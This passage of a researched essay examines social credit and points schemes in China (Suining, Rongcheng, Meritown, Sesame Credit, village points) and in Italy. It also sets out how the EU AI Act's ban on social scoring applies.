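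Global Voices (2010), a site that translates bloggers from around the world, collected further objections. Zhou Fang, an editor at the state news agency Xinhua, wrote in a blog post that ordinary people would be punished heavily for every small mistake while officials who broke the law went on living comfortably. Another blogger could find no law that authorised the scheme and no vote on it by the county's people's congress. A third thought it discriminated against the poor, since mostly poor people hawk goods where they shouldn't, or fall ill and cannot repay a loan. The 20 points for finding the county an investor strengthen this objection, because an unemployed street trader could easily lose points over her stall but had little chance of earning points that way.

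The scheme had one prominent supporter, Yi Zhongtian, a writer and professor at Xiamen University. He argued that people wanted the government to act on declining morals and that a county was a good place to try, because relatively few people lived there and officials could set the scheme up quickly. He was right if the alternative was to start with the whole country. But the people in the newspaper had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and the county could not withdraw their addresses once they were published.

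Suining's propaganda department wrote to the *Southern Metropolis Daily* to say that the scheme also covered officials and that the county respected privacy. The local government then published a 10,000-word defence called *Who Will Listen to Suining?*, which disappeared several days later. The county kept the scheme, although English-language articles have often reported that it closed. It dropped the deductions for a handful of acts but did not tell the press which ones. Jiangsu's officials still drew on Suining and other early pilots for the provincial system, and their 2015 plan encouraged counties to build their own schemes.

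### Rongcheng

Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, became the usual example in foreign reporting. Independent Media Institute's *Alongside China’s, Which Social Credit Systems Are Developing?* describes it as an early test case by 2013, with around 700,000 residents. Everyone started with 1,000 points, and ratings ranged from AAA to D. According to the South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China’s social credit system*, residents could gain or lose points in more than 200 ways.

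According to the economics blog econlife (2018), a traffic ticket took off 5 points, a heroic act added 30, and drunk driving meant an automatic C. Residents could also gain points by giving blood or volunteering, and lose them for evading tax. Most people had an A. Those with good grades could hire a bicycle without a deposit and ride free for the first 90 minutes, and a AAA brought a discount on energy bills. Residents had to ask for their score at an office on the second floor of city hall, rather than seeing it in real time on a phone as many foreign readers imagined.

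City hall kept the record but relied on public and private organisations to report what people had done. In the countryside this could be very informal. A South China Morning Post reporter who visited the village of Jiakuang Majia found that its files gave one man 30 points for donating a television worth 3,000 yuan to the meeting room, as many as the city awarded for a heroic act. Two villagers had received 10 points each for having a son in the army in Tibet. The village committee gave villagers with high scores more rice, cooking oil and cash, and praised them on its noticeboards.

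It is hard to say whether any of this changed how people behaved. One 32-year-old entrepreneur told a journalist that drivers in Rongcheng now always stopped at crossings, at first because they feared losing points and later out of habit. The city had hoped for this, and it may well be true of him. But drivers who ignore crossings also risk ordinary traffic penalties, and the *South China Morning Post* found few residents who knew that the scheme existed, so the others could not have been responding to their scores.

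The Communist Party designated Rongcheng a model city for social credit, as the academic article *Hobbling Big Brother* notes. By 2022, MERICS was reporting that points pilots that went beyond people's legal duties had either stopped or become voluntary, and the Independent Media Institute reports that some cities switched to giving only rewards. Neither statement mentions Rongcheng, so it is less clear what later happened to its scheme.

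### How Meritown scores a resident

Much better evidence exists for a city of about a million people in north-east China, which the sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas call by the pseudonym "Meritown". Officials regard its scheme as a national model, and it covers a wider range of behaviour than any other in the country.

For *Trusting by Numbers* (2024), Liu and Rona-Tas classified every rule in the city's 2019 regulation, read 45 other local policy documents that mention credit, and looked up each offence in two databases of Chinese law. Between 2019 and 2022 they also observed three communities and conducted more than 100 interviews with residents and officials. Stanford SCCEI's brief summarises the main results.

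The regulation contains 389 rules, of which 124 reward people and 265 penalise them. Every adult has a score tied to their national identity number. Scores fall into eight bands, from AAA to D, and each adult starts with 1,000 points, which is an A. Residents rated AAA get perks such as discounted heating, while those rated D face police monitoring. A local office runs the scheme and answers to both the city's Party secretary and its mayor.

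Traffic police and banks pass their existing records to this office. For everyday conduct, such as how people dispose of their rubbish, the office depends on reports from the staff of village and residential committees. These committees are formally self-governing but do much of the local government's routine work, and their staff tend to know the people they report on. Residents can appeal online against changes to their scores.

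Suppose a schoolteacher in Meritown has a busy couple of years. The teacher is invented, but the brief gives all of these entries:

| Entry | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 1,000 |
| Works as a private tutor on the side | −20 | 980 |
| Goes without a mask during the pandemic | −10 | 970 |
| Abuses a family member | −50 | 920 |
| Volunteers for 300 hours | +50 | 970 |
| Takes part in disease control | +100 | 1,070 |

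The teacher finishes 70 points ahead of a colleague who did none of these things. Without the pandemic entries and the tutoring, the teacher would be back at 1,000, because the volunteering cancels out the abuse. This is the same exchange as in Clara's case, but with real point values and a more serious wrong. Earning the points back does not resolve any police matter over the abuse.

The brief gives two inconsistent rates for volunteering. Ordinary citizens earn 2 points for every 10 hours, so 300 hours should earn 60 points rather than 50. A cap on volunteering points or a separate award for reaching 300 hours could explain the difference, but the brief mentions neither. The difference matters little to the example, since at the higher rate the teacher would come out 10 points ahead.

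Other exchange rates are just as odd. Volunteering earns 2 points for 10 hours, so the single reward for disease control is worth 500 hours of volunteering, and making up for one missing mask takes 50 hours. The head of a company that goes bankrupt can lose 50 points, the same as for abusing a relative, although firms often fail through bad luck. Liu and Rona-Tas observe that a legal system would look at intent and context before treating such different acts as equal. In *From Datafication to Data State*, Cheung and Chen also list judging people out of context as one of the inherent defects of Chinese social credit.

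In Meritown, 71 "severe" offences lower a resident's band directly, whatever their points total. Someone with a AAA who is convicted of drunk driving, for example, drops to a B. This is a sensible way to stop residents from offsetting serious offences with points earned elsewhere. It is strange, then, that the city left at least some abuse of relatives under the ordinary points rules, which let a resident earn back the lost points.

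### The law and the petitioners

About 66 per cent of the offences for which the city deducted points were already subject to penalties under existing law or regulations, as were 83 per cent of the severe ones. These figures support the view that alarm about social credit is exaggerated, because the city was mostly adding its own consequences to things that were already illegal. But the deduction is still a second punishment, and no court has weighed it against the first.

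If the 66 per cent refers to all 265 penalties, around 90 of them had no such basis, along with about a dozen of the severe offences. In these cases the city was using the scheme to extend its authority into moral and social matters that the law did not regulate.

A points office can also act much faster than a legislature. Meritown added rewards for volunteering during a campaign to get people involved in civic life. When Covid-19 arrived, it quickly added the penalty for not wearing a mask and the reward for disease control. Meritown was a model city, and it added the mask penalty even though the national planning agency had issued a statement against punitive scores in 2019.

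Political conduct accounts for the largest share of the 71 offences that the city treated as severe, at 25 per cent, or about 18. Economic offences and those the researchers classed as unspecified make up 20 per cent each. Defying authority makes up 15 per cent, and disorderly conduct and moral or ethical failings make up 10 per cent each.

Petitioning the local government accounts for 67 per cent of the political offences. Petitioning is an old and legal practice in China, in which people take a grievance, such as a demolished house or unpaid compensation, to a government office and ask it to act. Local officials often discourage it. In Meritown, the people who would have to answer many of these complaints also supervise the office that deducts the points. A resident who believes the mayor's staff have cheated her must therefore consider whether she will lose an A rating by complaining.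 Penalties for drunk driving create no such conflict of interest. It is hard to see how punishing petitioners helps anyone judge whether a person is trustworthy.

### Officials and villagers

Meritown's rules do not support one of the complaints made about Suining, that ordinary people would suffer while officials carried on as before. Most of the rules apply to everyone, including 81 per cent of the rewards and 67 per cent of the penalties, but government and military personnel face the most detailed rules of any group. Government staff can lose points for playing cards at work or for showing a bad attitude towards the people they serve. They also have to earn bonus points every year to stay eligible for promotion. Since 2020 they have been able to earn these only by volunteering, so some of Meritown's volunteers may be government staff seeking promotion.

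The people supervised most closely also have the best chances of a reward. Officials can earn points in more ways than other people, which makes a AAA rating easier to reach, while ordinary residents depend mostly on small rewards such as the 2 points for 10 hours. Business owners and professionals come second to officials in both supervision and chances of a reward.

Rural residents face 28 per cent of penalties and get 6 per cent of reward opportunities, compared with 12 per cent and 48 per cent for urban residents. These percentages probably refer only to rules aimed at particular groups. If 81 per cent of rewards are open to everybody, only 19 per cent are left for particular groups, so the urban share cannot be 48 per cent of all rewards. On this reading, there would be about 24 targeted rewards, with about 11 for urban residents and one or two for rural residents, and about 87 targeted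 penalties, with about 24 for rural residents and 10 for urban residents.

On that reading, the bias is real but rests on a few dozen of the 389 rules. Counting rules also doesn't show how many points people lost under them. A single penalty that village staff apply every week could do more harm than ten that nobody applies.

### The case for points

Chinese officials say that schemes like these promote order, encourage "civilised" behaviour and let the government deal with problems that legal tools do not reach. The schemes are also cheap. Suining paid 800,000 yuan for its system, or about 0.6 yuan per resident, not counting the time people spent collecting the entries. Deducting points takes less effort than prosecuting someone, and is arguably kinder to a person who drops litter. But it takes less effort largely because no court hears the accused or asks what they meant to do. That may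 be acceptable for litter if appeals work well, but it is much harder to accept for petitioning or for an entry as vague as a "bad attitude".

The argument from order also assumes that the records describe how people behave. Liu's doctoral dissertation on Meritown, *Governing Everything*, gives reasons to doubt this. The city could not observe most behaviour, so it relied on committees and other bodies, each with its own interests. Officials needed evidence that they were governing well, and the staff below them produced data about certain groups for certain purposes. Liu compares the result to a zoo, where a visitor sees animals but learns little about how they live in the wild. If he is right, the number of AAA residents might rise because someone had asked for an increase, without any change in behaviour.

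Recognition for volunteers is the most appealing part of the operators' case. Many people help their neighbours without any thanks, and a heating discount is a pleasant way to thank them. A scheme that did this reliably would deserve some praise, even from people who dislike its penalties. Meritown's rules don't show whether the right people get the points, but a study of another scheme in northern China, in Longshan, includes records that can be used to check this.

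*Moral Digital Governance on the Ground*, a paper presented in August 2026, draws on 2,362,201 participation records from 2019 to 2023, 135 interviews and ten months of observation. Longshan's residents could earn a few points through activities run by their own community, or many more through city-level activities. Volunteer hours were supposed to determine which level an activity belonged to, but the people running the scheme applied the rules flexibly. A small group with good access to city-level activities took part often and scored highest, while most residents took part occasionally in their own communities and scored low.

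The most active and highest-scoring participants were *dama* (a colloquial term for middle-aged and older women), who had free time and knew the organisers well. Party members who still had jobs came second, because they had connections but less time. Freelance and retired sanitation and maintenance workers had time and had taken part repeatedly, but their scores stayed close to zero, mainly because they did not know the organisers.

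## Voluntary scores and village points in China

Nobody in Meritown applied for a score, but China also has voluntary scores, offered by technology companies and a few city governments, and thousands of village schemes that officials describe as self-government. If being able to refuse protects people, they should fare better under these schemes than under the compulsory city scoring schemes.

### Sesame Credit

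Ant, the finance affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, launched Sesame Credit (*Zhima* in Chinese) in January 2015 for users of its payment app, Alipay. Many Chinese consumers had never borrowed from a bank, so lenders had no history to check. Ant proposed to judge them on five things: any credit history they had, ability to keep to contracts, personal details, behaviour and preferences, and social connections. It kept the formula secret. In Sixth Tone's *‘Moral Bank’ Rewards Upright Citizens*, a Sesame press officer would say only that the company judged customers "objectively, by way of big data and cloud-computing".

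Drivers in Rongcheng could find out how many points they would lose for a traffic ticket, but Sesame users could not find out how much a friend's unpaid debts might lower their scores. This lack of information led to rumours. Alibaba's technology director suggested in an interview that people who played too many video games might be less trustworthy. Foreign outlets then reported that Chinese citizens lost social credit for gaming, although Sesame never counted gaming in its scores.

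A score above about 600 brought privileges, mostly waived deposits on hotels, bicycles and hire cars. One user with just over 700 points said she had rented a home without a deposit, and another with 750 had got a visa for Singapore in two days instead of thirty. Alibaba's marketplace, Taobao, let buyers and sellers with high scores vote on changes to its rules. A bicycle deposit protects the owner if the bicycle isn't returned, so it makes sense to waive it for customers who bring bicycles back. Sesame also counted whether users turned up for hotel bookings, but the connection between that and voting on Taobao's rules is less clear.

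Sesame was one of the eight companies that the central bank invited into personal credit reporting but never licensed. By April 2017, according to Caixin's *Guinea-Pig Firms Slow to Help China Create Credit-Reporting System* (2017), none of them had completed the trial. Wan Cunzhi, the official in charge, called their preparation "far below market demand and regulatory standards". He said the companies did not fully know the rules on collecting credit information and might make errors in their reports. The data also showed no statistically significant link between what Sesame measured and users' ability to repay loans, which a credit score is supposed to predict.

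In 2018 the central bank licensed a shared bureau, Baihang, instead. An industry association took 36 per cent of it and the eight companies split the rest. From then on, private companies could no longer provide personal credit information on their own, Liu Xiao (2018) reported in *Launch of Unified Platform Boots Private Firms From Personal Credit Business*. But Baihang still needed their data. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Alibaba and Tencent refuse to share loans data* cites a Baihang employee and a former Tencent employee, who said that Alibaba and Tencent, the two companies with the most customer data, withheld their loan records. Their refusal is hard to reconcile with the common view of Sesame as an arm of the government.

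Alipay enrolled users in Sesame Credit by default at least once, which weakens the defence that they had agreed to take part. In November 2017, Sesame said it did not share scores or data with anyone, including the government, without the user's prior consent, as Fintech Nexus' *Zhima (Sesame) Credit Responds to FT Article* (2017) reported. Within two months, Alipay offered its users a free profile of their shopping, and a small, already ticked box at the bottom of the opening page enrolled them in Sesame Credit. After an outcry, Ant changed the setting and called its own decision "extremely idiotic", according to American Banker's *Jack Ma's Ant apologizes for baiting users into credit system*.

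Enrolment also let Ant pass details of people's income, savings and shopping to third parties, which is why the internet regulator summoned the company. Privacy International's *Chinese regulator rebukes Ant Financial for automatic credit scoring enrollment* puts the number enrolled at 520 million. That appears to be Alipay's whole membership, but the box could enrol only people who opened the shopping profile.

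A more difficult case came in 2021, when Ant's consumer-loan service, Huabei, began sending users' credit limits and repayment records to the central bank. Asia Business Daily's *Ant Group Raises White Flag* reports that Huabei asked for consent but barred anyone who refused from using the service. The demand was not outrageous, since lenders in many countries report loans to credit bureaus and Huabei did not share what people had bought. But someone who relied on Huabei to cover their monthly expenses could hardly refuse.

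In 2026 Sesame is still a loyalty programme for Alibaba's services, but Ant has returned to credit reporting through a separate joint venture, Qiantang Credit. When Qiantang applied for a licence in 2021, Ant and a state-backed tourism investment company were each due to own 35 per cent of it, according to Euronews (2021). The central bank approved the application in November 2024, according to KPL's *China approves third firm on personal credit reporting* (2024). State-owned companies hold more than half of Qiantang's shares. A fourth bureau, planned for Shanghai, would be at least 70 per cent state-owned, according to Caixin's *Shanghai SOE to Lead New Personal Credit Reporting Firm* (2025). Refusing Sesame a licence kept one company's secret formula out of the credit system but left the state with a larger share of the business.

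Tencent, which runs WeChat, tried to launch its own score on 30 January 2018. Users who entered their name, phone number and identity number got a score from 300 to 850, based on their loan repayments, assets, behaviour and social networks. The service was down by the next afternoon. The central bank had ordered Tencent to withdraw it, mainly over the misuse of personal credit information, according to a source close to the regulators cited in *Tencent Pulls Credit Scoring Service, Source Says* (Liu Xiao, 2018). The regulators had no lasting objection to companies scoring their customers, since Tencent later brought out a WeChat Pay Score for every user with a Chinese identity number, according to South China Morning Post's *WeChat rolls out its own credit system nationwide, rivaling Alipay’s Sesame Credit*.

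### The apps in Xiamen and Fuzhou

In 2018 five fairly rich cities near the east coast introduced personal scores. Dev Lewis, a researcher at Digital Asia Hub, visited two of them, Xiamen and Fuzhou, in the spring of 2019. Xiamen named its score Bailu, after the egret, and Fuzhou named its Moli, after jasmine. Both scores ran from 0 to 1,000. Only registered long-term residents or people with local household registration could sign up, which left out more recent migrants.

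The scores used only public records, which Fuzhou collected from more than 630 public bodies and state-owned companies. The records covered people's education, jobs, marriages, honours, good works, overdue bills and breaches of the law. Shopping and social media posts did not count. Residents could raise their scores by giving blood, volunteering, sorting their waste, taking public transport, or working as a teacher or doctor. Lewis noted that the records would contain less information about people who worked for private companies.

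Xiamen adapted the model behind FICO, the best-known American credit score, to a different set of variables. Fuzhou built its own model with six variables. One of them, "employment strength", supposedly measured how hard-working and conscientious a person was. The apps described the variables briefly, as in this example, but didn't give a formula. Neither city used machine learning, although officials in both hoped to and saw Sesame as the example to follow.

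Moli users started with 500 points, and the average score in both cities was between 600 and 650. A Moli score of 686 brought 20 per cent off every subway ride. Fuzhou deducted between 5 and 150 points for each of nearly 50 listed offences, with an average of 62 for those handled by the traffic police. A commuter with 686 points who lost 62 for a traffic offence would drop to 624 and pay full fare, as well as the ordinary fine. Neither city directly punished anyone for a low score, and officials told Lewis that they had no plans to, because no law would have allowed it.

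Most of the rewards do very little harm to other residents. In Xiamen, for example, 55,562 people used their score to borrow library books without leaving a deposit. But the priority queue at one of Fuzhou's district offices presumably made other people wait longer, unless the office took on more staff. People with more than 683 points often waited half as long as everyone else, and the manager said the work had become harder since the office introduced the queue.

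Enrolment was low. Lewis wrote in an article for the British innovation foundation Nesta that less than a third of either city's population had registered. According to the counts he collected in spring 2019, Xiamen had 210,059 users among 4.1 million people, or about 5 per cent, and Fuzhou had 1.7 million among 6.9 million, or about 25 per cent. Lewis gives Fuzhou's share as 21 per cent, which doesn't match his own population figure.

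Fuzhou put Moli inside an app that people used every day to ride the subway, so its higher number is not evidence that residents were keener on having a score. Several users told Lewis that the subway was the only reason they had one. They knew little about it, even though it could have made their journeys cheaper. In Xiamen, he met nobody outside the library who had heard of Bailu. Fuzhou and Alipay both gained members by attaching the score to something people already wanted, though Fuzhou did not trick anyone as Alipay did with its ticked box.

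### Village points

Village schemes are much more common. In July 2020 the Party's rural policy office and the agriculture ministry told local governments to promote the use of points in village governance. By June 2023, according to LINE Today, 6,883 villages in Chongqing had adopted them, or 78.5 per cent of the municipality's total, and Chongqing had promised to extend them to the rest.

One of the national models is Xinqi, a village of 767 households in Ningxia, an underdeveloped region in the north-west. Zhou, Tang and Dai (2025), in *How Does Points System Facilitate Rural Revitalization?*, studied it between 2021 and 2023 and interviewed 11 villagers and 11 people involved in running the scheme. An elected committee of three to five villagers inspects households every Friday, and the village publishes the results each month. A point is worth about 1 yuan at a charity shop that stocks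 daily necessities and farm supplies. These are some of the entries in the tariff:

| Conduct | Points |
|---|---|
| Bringing an outside investor to the village | +50 |
| Setting an example by cooperating with land acquisition and demolition | +10 |
| Preventing "malicious petitioning" | +5 |
| Having a clean home at the weekly inspection | +3 |
| Making negative remarks in public | −2 |
| Littering | −3 |
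| "Malicious petitioning" | −5 |
| Accepting an excessive bride price | −10 |
| Severely depending on government supplies | −10 |

Xinqi's rules on petitions resemble Meritown's, but Xinqi also awards points to villagers who stop others from petitioning. A family that objects to the demolition of its house can lose 5 points for taking the matter to a government office, while a neighbour who talks them out of it gains 5. The scoring rules do not define what makes a petition "malicious".

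Officials set the rules in Xinqi, and villagers mostly apply them. Local administrators wrote the first version, and the city's Party secretary guided the revisions. Villagers then discussed the rules at assemblies and in courtyard meetings, and their representatives approved the points card. These meetings may well have improved the details, but villagers probably wouldn't have come up with awarding points for using the Party's study app on their own. *Shouldering the Burden*, a study of several rural counties, describes a wider Party policy of turning village committees into bodies that carry out its decisions, with mixed success. Electing the scoring committee therefore gives villagers some say over who inspects their kitchens but much less over the inspection criteria.

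Households have no obvious way to opt out of the scheme, although they can ignore the shop. Some villagers told the researchers that they felt pressure to conform even where the rules conflicted with their own beliefs. One followed rules without fully agreeing with them because "otherwise, people might think I don't support the collective". The money is too little to explain this pressure, since the 20,000 points the village awarded in the scheme's first year or so come to about 26 yuan per household. The monthly results probably matter more, because neighbours and relatives read them. Xinqi has since introduced anonymous voting, rotating committee seats and independent monitors, which suggests that the organisers also saw a problem.

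Zhou and colleagues generally approve of the scheme and credit it with cleaner streets and more active villagers. They had no comparison village, so other anti-poverty work could explain some of the improvement. The totals also suggest that either most homes failed their inspections or the committee was not visiting most of them. If every household had earned 3 points a week for a clean home, the village would have awarded nearly 120,000 points in a year from that entry alone. Five people would also struggle to inspect 767 homes in a day.

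Villages in Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, use an app called Xiangcun Ding. Wang, Sun and Li (2026), in *Rating villagers' morality*, visited ten villages in Jiande and found that the scoring looked automatic but depended on local government's authority and Alibaba's technical support. The scheme gained acceptance partly by borrowing from the work points of the Mao era, which older villagers would have recognised. Collective farms used those points to credit members for their labour and share out what the farm produced, whereas the app is used to assess people's morals.

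Fieldworkers have reported favouritism and odd point values more often than outright cheating. In Longshan, knowing the organisers helped people score well. In Jiakuang Majia, the village near Rongcheng where a donated television earned 30 points, the South China Morning Post found another man who had received 2 points for spending eight hours putting up a basketball hoop. At that rate, he would have to work 120 hours to match the television. In Xinqi, several entries on the points list overlap, so one morning of picking up litter might count as cleaning a public area, as voluntary labour and as support for sanitation. Claiming all three would be gaming the system, though the list can fairly be read as allowing it.

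A villager elsewhere in Zhejiang told China Daily, a state newspaper, that she had once held more than 300,000 points, mostly from sorting her rubbish strictly. That was about 2 per cent of all the points her village had issued, and enough at the shop's average rate for gifts worth roughly 5,000 yuan.

### Morality banks

In some places a good record also helps people to borrow. Yuyao, a small city in Zhejiang, set up a "moral bank" in May 2012 as a joint venture between a local bank and the Civilization Office, the government department that promotes good conduct. Ten villagers looked into each applicant's record of obeying the law, enthusiasm for public welfare, honesty and relations with neighbours, and turned their findings into a score. Sixth Tone, citing the Party's newspaper, reported that the scheme had lent 125 million yuan to 1,747 households within a few years, an average of roughly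 72,000 yuan each.

Village scores could plausibly help banks decide on loans, because a farmer with no credit history may be able to repay and the neighbours are likely to know. But they also know who complains about the village committee and who has fallen out with whom, and it is not clear that somebody on bad terms with the family next door is a worse credit risk. A bank could check by comparing scores with repayments. The head of the Civilization Office instead said that villagers' morality had improved a lot.

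China Daily describes a later version of the Yuyao scheme in which residents assess themselves, and the police, the tax office, the market regulator and banks also contribute to the evaluation. Residents with enough points get a lower interest rate, and they can also spend points on more than 300 services, including parking and haircuts. Villagers now depend less on ten people's opinion of them, but more government departments help decide who gets a cheap loan. Applying is voluntary, but a family that needs to borrow and doesn't apply faces a more expensive loan or none.

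### What people in China say about social credit

Between February and April 2018, Genia Kostka, a political scientist at the Freie Universität Berlin, ran the first large survey of opinion on social credit, published in 2019. Her 2,209 respondents matched China's internet users aged 14 to 65 by age, gender and region. MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular* reports that 80 per cent approved, 19 per cent were neutral and 1 per cent disapproved. Support was strongest among older people and among richer, better-educated city residents.

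It is less clear what they were approving of. More than 80 per cent used a commercial score, usually Sesame, while only 7 per cent believed that they were in a local government scheme. Even that figure is probably too high. Of the 43 per cent who lived in a place with a government pilot, 11 per cent knew they were in it, or about 5 per cent of the whole sample. The other 2 per cent or so must have lived in places that had no pilot. For most respondents, social credit meant an app that waived deposits, or perhaps a way to check whether a restaurant was clean. The survey is good evidence that people liked Sesame, but much weaker evidence of what they thought of Meritown.

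People in an authoritarian state may be unwilling to criticise a government programme to a stranger, and Kostka accepted that the setting might have raised the approval figure. She also wrote in Good Authority that her 15 interviews matched the survey and gave her confidence that respondents were not hiding their views for fear of officials. This is weak evidence, because a person who is afraid to give a critical answer online is unlikely to feel safer talking to an interviewer. Approval of 80 per cent is also unremarkable for a Chinese survey. *Support for government in China* cites a 2018 World Values Survey result in which 94.6 per cent of people said that they trusted the national government.

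Some of the approval may reflect resignation. Kostka wrote in FES's *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?* that her respondents hardly worried about the government misusing their data for surveillance, and that most were convinced the intelligence services could get it anyway. Someone who believes this would see no loss of privacy in joining Sesame, and would gain the use of a bicycle without a deposit. Three-quarters of respondents also thought that Chinese society had a problem with trust and that social credit would be a good way to address it.

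A later survey is some evidence that people were not just giving the safe answer. SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* summarises work by Chuncheng Liu, who also studied Meritown. He again found high support among wealthy, educated and urban people, but Communist Party members were less likely than others to support the monitoring and punishment. If fear of the Party explained the results, its members should have been among the most enthusiastic. But members may feel safer speaking frankly, and they also have a reason to dislike these schemes, which often monitor officials more closely than anyone else.

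Experiments partly avoid this problem because they compare groups answering under the same conditions. In 2019 Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao surveyed 750 students at three leading Chinese universities and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read about social credit keeping order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Another read about political repression, such as punishing a citizen who criticised the government. A third read about both, and a control group read neither. According to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*, average support was 7.5 out of 10, and learning about repression lowered it by 12 per cent. Reading about public order made no difference, presumably because the students already knew about that role.

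The researchers also read 646 state media reports on social credit. Only 2.8 per cent were at all negative, and only one sentence in all the reports mentioned possible political repression. Learning about repression had a larger effect on students who got their information only from state media. These findings support the researchers' view that people approve of social credit partly because they don't know about the repression. Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because average support was still about 6.6 after a 12 per cent fall from 7.5. The true fall may be larger, however, because students who have just read about the state punishing a critic have a new reason to hide their disapproval.

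Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025), in *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, tested a related idea on 1,600 people in China. Describing the system in the critical terms that Western media use lowered support, but only among people who had been told that it monitored social behaviour. This fits the popularity of Sesame, since people seem fairly relaxed about a score they think concerns money and more open to criticism of one that covers how they live.

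Xu, Kostka and Cao also drew on a nationwide online survey of 2,028 people, in which 62 per cent said that they would look differently at a friend with a low score or hesitate to think well of them. Fuzhou's officials had no penalty for a low Moli score, but in a village that publishes its results every month, neighbours can penalise low scorers socially.

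## Bologna's reward app and the European ban on social scoring

On 29 March 2022 the northern Italian city of Bologna announced the "Smart Citizen Wallet", an app much like Fuzhou's Moli. Joining was voluntary, and the city planned to reward good conduct without penalising bad conduct. Bologna also has contested elections, a free press and oversight from a national data protection authority, so a municipal points scheme should be about as safe there as anywhere.

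### What the city planned

*Bologna* (Biscuolo, 2022), a post on an Italian technology mailing list, quoted the details from the newspaper *Corriere di Bologna*. Members would earn points for sorting their waste, using public transport, managing energy well, using the city's culture card and avoiding fines from the municipal police. The city had not settled the rewards, but it was considering discounts from the bus company Tper and the utility Hera, and on cultural activities. It planned a trial after the summer.

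Massimo Bugani, the councillor responsible, compared the app to collecting points at a supermarket. He said that participation would be voluntary and that people would consent by downloading the app. He expected many to join, and he wanted well-behaved residents to understand that they weren't losers and that good conduct was rewarded.

The supermarket comparison works for part of the plan. If Tper gives regular passengers cheaper tickets, it is using its own records to reward its own customers. But a supermarket has no record of its customers' parking fines. The wallet would create a mild form of spillover, because a member with a parking fine would pay it and also miss out on points towards something unrelated, such as a theatre ticket.

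Some residents would also find the points harder to earn. A large family in a badly insulated flat uses more energy than a couple in a new one, and a nurse whose shift ends after the last bus has to drive. They would lose nothing, but neighbours with easier lives would get more discounts.

Bugani had already promoted a "Citizen Wallet" in Rome, where he worked for the mayor, Virginia Raggi. Jungle World, a German weekly, reports that he did so from 2019 in close cooperation with the Chinese technology company Huawei. In Rome's trial, residents could earn points only by buying bus and metro tickets without cash and by rating the city's online services.

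Journalists disagreed about how closely the Italian projects resembled Chinese social credit. The European Conservative, a magazine, saw a "striking resemblance" in Bologna's app. LabParlamento's *Cittadinanza a punti altolà dal Garante privacy* considered the Italian projects very different from the Chinese model, which it wrongly described as a single ranking of all citizens. Bologna's app resembles apps like Moli, not the courts' blacklist.

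On the mailing list, Guido Vetere predicted that Romans would leave their wallets empty. But he thought the idea was a small step towards treating private life as something people trade with public institutions as well as companies. He jokingly proposed a wallet for politicians, who would lose the right to stand for office if their score fell too low.

### What the regulator objected to

On 8 June 2022 Italy's data protection authority announced that it was investigating several schemes of this kind. Besides the wallet, LabParlamento describes two others:

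- "Pollicino" was an experimental survey of how people travel, run by a sustainable development foundation with several ministries and due to start in Bologna. Residents would share their data, apparently anonymously, and receive prizes from private partners.
- The town of Fidenza had a "fidelity card" for tenants in public housing. It scored their conduct and attached both benefits and sanctions to the score, up to the loss of the tenancy.

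The authority feared that profiling would lead to "citizenship by points", with harmful legal consequences for people's rights and freedoms, especially those of vulnerable people. In Fidenza the danger is obvious, because a family could lose its home. The legal harm from missing a bus discount is less clear, and the authority acted before anyone had been harmed.

The objection to relying on consent applies more directly to Bologna. Citino, discussing Pollicino in *Cittadinanza a punti e social scoring*, explains that a citizen's consent is not a sufficient legal basis for such a project. Under European data protection law, a public body generally needs a legal duty or a task in the public interest to use personal data. Bugani's assurance that nobody would have to join therefore addressed the worry about coercion, but it did not establish that the city had the authority to run the scheme.

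Two other matters that the authority, known as the Garante privacy, dealt with that spring suggest how it might have approached the wallet. Its annual report for 2022 describes both. In one, a company wanted a council's list of waste-tax payers so that it could refund the tax as credit to spend at participating shops. The Garante found no lawful basis for handing over the list. It said the plan was not part of the council's public service and would have exposed residents to a financial system designed to steer their purchases.

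In the other case, a waste company installed cameras to catch people breaking the rules, then posted some of the footage on Facebook, where viewers could identify the people filmed. The Garante penalised both the company and the council for using the images for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Suining's officials similarly printed late gas bills in the newspaper.

In *Sul crinale tra data altruism e social scoring*, Vigorito (2023) examined the Italian projects and warned that their rewards could lead to discrimination. The "data altruism" in the title is the EU Data Governance Act's term for voluntarily sharing data for the public good. The Act's definition allows no payment beyond the person's costs, so prizes from sponsors fit it badly.

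Vigorito also reports that surveillance scholars worry about autonomy when a scheme works like a game, because people adjust their behaviour to raise their score and may end up policing themselves without noticing. That is plausible, but the article has no measurements from Bologna, and low enrolment in Xiamen suggests that many residents would ignore such a scheme.

The Garante reported that its inquiries into local schemes for "virtuous" conduct were still under way at the end of that reporting year. Its concerns included mass data collection and the profiling of vulnerable people, but it did not name Bologna. It is unclear how the Bologna inquiry ended or whether the wallet got beyond the planned trial. The case is good evidence that a voluntary, rewards-only scheme can attract a regulator's attention, but it provides little evidence of how such a scheme affects its participants.

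### The European ban, element by element

The EU has since banned some kinds of social scoring outright, in Article 5(1)(c) of its 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, nearly three years after Bologna's announcement. It prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system that evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to worse treatment of either of two kinds:

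- treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from;
- treatment that is unjustified, or disproportionate to the behaviour or its gravity.

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published on 4 February 2025, explains how the Commission interprets each element of the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

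The Act defines an **AI system**, roughly, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the Commission issued separate guidelines on this definition. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. An ordinary points tariff is such a rule, so a computer is not an AI system merely because it adds up the points. Where a person also has a say in the result, the Commission asks whether the AI's output played a sufficiently important role.

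The ban applies only to scores based on data that spans a period of time, so a single rating from one specific context doesn't normally count. The score can be a number, a ranking or a label. The ban protects people and groups of people but generally not companies, so it leaves out most of what China's national programme does. A company's score is covered if it is built from the conduct of its staff and directly affects them.

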